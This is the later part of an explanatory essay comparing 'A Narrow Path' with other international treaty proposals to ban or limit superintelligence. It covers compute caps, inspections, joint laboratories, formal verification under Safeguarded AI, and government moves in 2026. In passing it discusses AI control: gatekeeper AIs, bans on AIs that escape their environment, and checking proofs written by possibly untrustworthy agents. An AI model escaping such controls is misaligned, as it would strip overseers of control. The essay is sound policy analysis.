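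Dalrymple's approach has the same parts: a mathematical model of the surroundings, a specification, and a proof that a simple program can check. The proof can be flawless even if the model or the specification is wrong. For example, if the model leaves out rain, a tank with no roof can still overflow. And a computer that never runs the pump satisfies the specification but leaves the town without water. Dalrymple insists on modelling the surroundings because physical harm happens there, and a specification that covers only a system's inputs and outputs cannot rule it out. For complicated systems, he would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

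Safe-by-design engineering means doing this work before building. The designer of a nuclear power plant must show in advance that heavy rain will not make it explode, and Miotti wants AI developers to show how their systems can fail and that any failure will be graceful. Developers could begin with the core components and with proofs that hold under stated conditions, for instance that the AI has limited compute and no internet access. Miotti does not ask for a complete proof at the start.

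He mentions military helicopters as a precedent. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the research programme behind this example, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers used formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, which withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

These precedents support the plan's ban on AIs that break out of their environment better than its ban on unbounded systems. Programmers can define exactly what it means for a program to stay off a network, but nobody has a comparable definition of helping someone design a pathogen. Whether an answer helps depends on what it means and what the reader already knows.

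### Safeguarded AI and the new mathematical proofs

Miotti cited Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, as a sign that work on specification had begun. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme's original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that a successful trial, perhaps in balancing an electricity grid, would convince rival powers to use advanced AI only in this way. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that they could rationally agree to this if the route took less than 15 years and delivered over 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The plan's ban lasts longer than 15 years, so either the science must be ready early or the treaty's inspections and shared benefits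 must make a longer wait worthwhile.

In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped the programme's machine learning part because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, wrote in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that part had gone to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

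Phase 2 would benefit from these tools, but the programme no longer relies on the international consensus that the plan needs. It also uses many general AI agents to write the proofs, whereas Miotti had in mind a narrow system, like AlphaFold but for proving things about software. The plan might restrict the general agents that now make the research fast. To address a related worry that the agents may be untrustworthy, Ammann has independent software check their proofs, though how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable they are.

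Proof used to be the main difficulty, because the effort it required grew too quickly with the size of the system. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can remove much of this difficulty. For example, Anthropic's newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it so that a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. This statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, so all the difficulty is in the proof.

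When AI acts in the world, much of the difficulty lies in stating what has to be proved. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot check whether those premises match reality, for example whether a tank they describe actually has a roof. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit these with great care. AI can help draft them, but somebody still has to decide whether a draft captures what people want. Some properties of large neural networks may also remain too hard to prove. Ammann doubts that a conventional proof is always feasible even for a network that controls a power grid, and proposes training AI to find certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

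### Power, wealth and what to leave to people

Specifications also involve political choices. A mathematician can prove that the chance of an accident is below one in a million, but not that the people at risk should accept it. Ammann's programme therefore funds research on how affected groups could deliberate about acceptable risks.

Miotti acknowledges that larger questions would remain after Phase 2 succeeded. Whoever controls an AI that can automate large amounts of labour will have enormous economic and military power. He relies on GUARD's shared benefits to stop one country from keeping all that power. But the benefits would go to states, and a government could receive its share while its citizens lost their jobs and got nothing. This could happen well before Phase 2 is complete, since Miotti expects AI to automate most labour during the 20-year ban even without superintelligence.

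Societies would also have to decide what they do not want to automate. Miotti thinks political leaders should remain human, but wants people to settle such questions through democratic deliberation. He argues that more technology would not resolve them because some wishes conflict. Only one person can be the best at something, and a society that spends its new wealth on exploring space cannot also spend it on making everyone rich immediately. The research organisation Forethought likewise favours decision-making processes that let better arguments win over time, instead of aiming for one fixed idea of a good society.

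*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes two ways humanity could lose the ability to make these choices. A small group could seize it, or competition could erode it until nobody was in charge. *A Narrow Path* offers a good deal of protection against erosion because its treaty restrains competition, but less against seizure because it concentrates the most advanced research in one laboratory. Sharing GUARD's products would not remove that danger if a few governments controlled the laboratory. GUARD's members would need to agree on voting rights and outside oversight when they sign the treaty in Phase 1, before any of them has a powerful system to lose.

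## How the plan compares with other treaty proposals and with what governments have done

Several competing proposals share the premise of *A Narrow Path*. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) wrote *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It proposes a broad treaty under which governments would sign general principles first and negotiate protocols on particular problems afterwards, as they did for climate change. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on computing limits and legal liability. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other treaty proposals and then proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the most detailed of these proposals, *An International Agreement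 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who may go further | How states enforce it | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AIs that improve other AIs or escape, and unbounded systems | GUARD, for research closed to companies | IASC inspections, mutual monitoring, a limit on data centres | At least 20 years, and in principle a solution to the control problem |
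| MIRI agreement | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, further training of older models above $10^{23}$, and research towards superintelligence | Nobody, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Chips in monitored sites, inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Reliable alignment methods and strong controls on misuse, with no fixed date |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Models that safety institutes judge too risky, above a compute threshold the institutes would set | Nobody, including an international laboratory | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections | The institutes' judgement that the risk is acceptable |
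| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AI with an unacceptable risk, with no compute figure | A joint laboratory, up to that level of risk | Licences, a monitoring agency, sanctions | Safety methods that make the risk tolerable |
| Aguirre | More than $10^{27}$ FLOP in total behind a model's output, or a speed above $10^{20}$ FLOP per second | Nobody | Controls built into chips, national law, liability | Scientific understanding and a worldwide debate |

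### Where the limits fall

Aguirre's cap on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The MIRI team chose a figure below what companies had already used (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at MIRI's cap in about six years would be as capable as one trained at Aguirre's cap today.

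The caps have different purposes. Aguirre intended his as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and set it higher than the compute any model had used by March 2025. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop AGI unless it is quite low. For AGI he relies on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does whether or not it was careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A country could pass such a law on its own, which is an advantage over every treaty discussed here. But liability cannot work if the harm leaves nobody alive to sue, and Aguirre agrees that regulation must eventually be the main safeguard.

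MIRI's team wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, which is close to where *A Narrow Path* draws its line. Their limit on training comes with a limit on hardware. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second, so a cluster of 16 would take

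$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds}$$

or about a week, to reach the level at which monitoring begins. It would need two years to reach the ban. This is the breakout time for someone who cheats with the largest cluster that inspectors ignore. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in eight months, and after another such year in less than three.

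Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid choosing a number by dividing the decision in two. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, as they do for nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists would then decide which systems exceed that risk. Each group would answer the question it is competent to answer, and citizens could see how much danger they are accepting, which they cannot see from a limit in FLOP. However, inspectors cannot use a risk limit until someone can measure the risk. Until then, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious credible estimate, which might ban many current models.

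The conditional treaty depends even more on measurement. Scholefield and colleagues want safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. They also say that states should pause a model's development if the institutes determine that it does. An institute that finds nothing alarming but does not trust its own tests would have reached neither conclusion. This will probably be the usual case, since Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations as immature. The drafters would first have to decide how the treaty treats such doubt. If doubt counts against the developer, the treaty could halt almost all frontier training, but if it counts in the developer's favour, the treaty will halt very little.

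### Restricting research

The MIRI agreement would also control or ban research into much more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. *A Narrow Path* would stop AIs from doing this kind of work but let people continue. MIRI's team does not like restricting research, but thinks that a limit on compute alone would not last. Algorithms improve steadily, and sometimes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at once. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no one could detect it by counting chips.

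Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. MIRI's team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

These rules close the largest technical gap in Phase 1, but they have serious drawbacks. Governments would track thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong, and the team admits that some of its measures could help authoritarian governments. It considers the alternative worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have unrivalled power with little public oversight.

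Keeping track of people also becomes less useful once AI can do the research. The agreement focuses on training, and the team warns that if somebody has already trained a model that can automate much of AI development, governments will need more intrusive controls on how people run it. In November 2025 the team believed that the agreement would be enough if states adopted it immediately. A government considering it now should not assume that this is still true, because the time horizons METR measures for AI models have grown so much since then.

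### Whether a joint laboratory helps

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a joint laboratory for much the same reason as Miotti: competing developers cut corners on safety. Their laboratory could build systems too risky for companies, but a political council would first have to authorise them, on the monitoring agency's recommendation and only where the benefits to the world justified it. The ban on unacceptable risks would apply to the laboratory too. If AI advanced quickly and control methods did not, its researchers would have to refrain from training the most powerful models they could.

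Scholefield and colleagues would give an international laboratory no exemption, and MIRI's team shares the objection to MAGIC that an international body knows no better than anyone else how to make advanced AI safe. One reader of the summary of *A Narrow Path* described the core idea as a variant of the Manhattan Project with a focus on stability and a ban on competitors. The comparison is uncomfortable because the Manhattan Project succeeded in building the bomb. GUARD would have a different goal but would also combine the best experts, exceptional resources and secrecy.

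MIRI's team might still accept a joint project eventually. Its possible conditions for lifting the ban include a cautious, globally monitored AI project and an alignment field that has succeeded for years. The disagreement is therefore largely about when a joint project should start. GUARD would open under the treaty and help develop the science of control, whereas MIRI's project would wait until much of that science existed.

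Researchers have plenty to learn from existing models before they need more capable ones, and a halt would not take existing models away. Companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and the MIRI agreement would let people keep using them. Later models are stronger. This weakens the best argument for opening early, which is that researchers need powerful AI to practise on if they are to learn to control it.

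A laboratory that studied existing models and built narrow scientific tools would also be less likely to leak methods that shorten breakout times, and would still have something to offer members. This is a good reason to start with a modest GUARD, under a ceiling like the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose. They also point out that governments are more likely to accept and honour promises to share wealth if they make them before the wealth exists. Members could therefore agree on their shares at the start, whatever they decide about the laboratory.

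The proposals also differ in what happens when governments cannot agree to end the restriction. The Executive Council of the MIRI agreement, initially the United States and China, would act only by consensus, so either country could keep the limits in place. A fixed-term ban would lapse after 20 years unless governments agreed to renew it. MIRI's rule is safer if the science needed to end the restriction safely is not ready by then.

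### Whether a coalition is enough

A treaty is unlikely to begin with every country as a member. MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, and the cautious countries would have given up their lead to less cautious ones.

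In a post on LessWrong, MIRI replies that outsiders cannot get far without chips. American firms design most AI chips, TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to supply anyone else, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would check that nobody was using the coalition's own chips remotely for banned work, and would forbid their citizens to fund or assist such work abroad. For Taiwan, whose status China disputes, the draft follows the precedent of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts from the IAEA under an arrangement that includes the United States, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

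Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, while outsiders would face sanctions and import bans on their AI services. MIRI's *Summary* explains that if those measures failed, states could use cyber operations or narrow military strikes against facilities developing superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would have to exhaust the alternatives first. They would also have to limit the harm to others, justify their actions publicly and stop when the project stopped.

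This argument is strong when the outsider is a small country with few chips, but weaker when it is a determined state. One of MIRI's examples is North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world has so far survived that failure, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive failing to stop a state from building one. MIRI concedes that no partial coalition can eliminate the risk and that a few emigrating researchers could help a rogue programme disproportionately. It also concedes that better algorithms might in time cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, although it thinks this would take a country with little compute many years.

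Force is of little use against a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence is worth considering but warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as security improves. A government might then consider a missile strike on a data centre, which would risk nuclear escalation.

The coalition would also have trouble disciplining its leaders. A council that decides by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members, could not rule against either of them. If one cheated, the other could retaliate by itself, as it could without a treaty, though inspections should give it earlier warning. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help to neutralise its chip clusters, but a state leaving to build superintelligence would almost certainly refuse to help.

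Aguirre observes that great powers have seldom been stopped from developing a technology they strongly wanted, and that when they have held back, as with cloned soldiers, they did so by choice. The United States and China therefore have to want the ban, though a coalition can probably hold back most other countries. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks the two should want it, for the same reason as Miotti, but a government that expects to control superintelligence will not accept that reason.

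### What governments had done by December 2026

In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination on superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions. Heads of state also signed a joint statement that autumn, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI. Phase 0's first prohibition is also on recursive self-improvement.

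That month the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

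MIRI expects governments to approach a treaty in stages. The two countries would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips and research at home. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most powerful systems and give each other notice of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the reported agreements don't provide for tracking chips or giving notice of training runs, both of which an IASC would need, or for anything like GUARD.

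Britain's proposal comes somewhat closer to an inspectorate. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The IASC would want disclosure and independent checks too, but it would also have to count a rival's chips and confirm that its bans were in force. A government can support independent checks without accepting either. "Beneficial use" could lead to some sharing of benefits, though a joint laboratory would be a much larger commitment.

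Language about human control also leaves open whether to develop superintelligence. A leader who thinks scientists will soon be able to control a superintelligence can promise to keep humans in charge and still fund its development. *A Narrow Path* would forbid that development during the ban, however confident the leader was.

Britain is also taking the steps in a different order from *A Narrow Path*, in which national bans come first and the treaty protects them. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Some legislators are following the plan's order. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both Britain and the United States. US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled one in September that would permanently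 ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a law would put part of Phase 0 in place, but without the treaty meant to make it last.

### What ControlAI asks for now

ControlAI still campaigns for national bans and a treaty. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* presents *A Narrow Path* as groundwork and asks supporters to persuade lawmakers, officials and journalists one by one. ControlAI wants each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research, and license advanced AI. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Countries that had passed these laws would then press for a treaty. The document mentions neither the IASC nor GUARD.

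The lobbying has had some success. More than 20 British parliamentarians supported the campaign in its first three months, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada were warning of an extinction-level threat and calling for binding limits. It proposes a "trust but verify" treaty whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build superintelligence. It also warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

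ControlAI opposes a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms or building abroad, while the United States weakened itself. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have originally cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73 to train. They recommend an international agreement whose terms take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

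Leahy and Alfour think any country should ban superintelligence itself without waiting, but say that giving up any of its "precursors" alone would hurt the United States. This is hard to reconcile with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which counts automated AI research as a precursor and asks each country to prohibit it immediately. An American senator could reasonably ask ControlAI which advice to follow. Leahy and Alfour's GPT-2 figures also show how quickly Phase 1's limit on data centres could become too high.

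ControlAI still promotes the treaty and the verification of Phase 1, but these campaign documents do not include GUARD, the joint laboratory, or any programme like Phase 2. A campaign has good reason to concentrate on one simple demand, and leaving out GUARD avoids the objection that the laboratory might build what the treaty bans. But GUARD was the plan's main reward for joining. Without it, a country such as Nigeria would have only the fear of extinction and the threat of sanctions as reasons to sign, whereas MIRI's coalition would at least offer it computing power.
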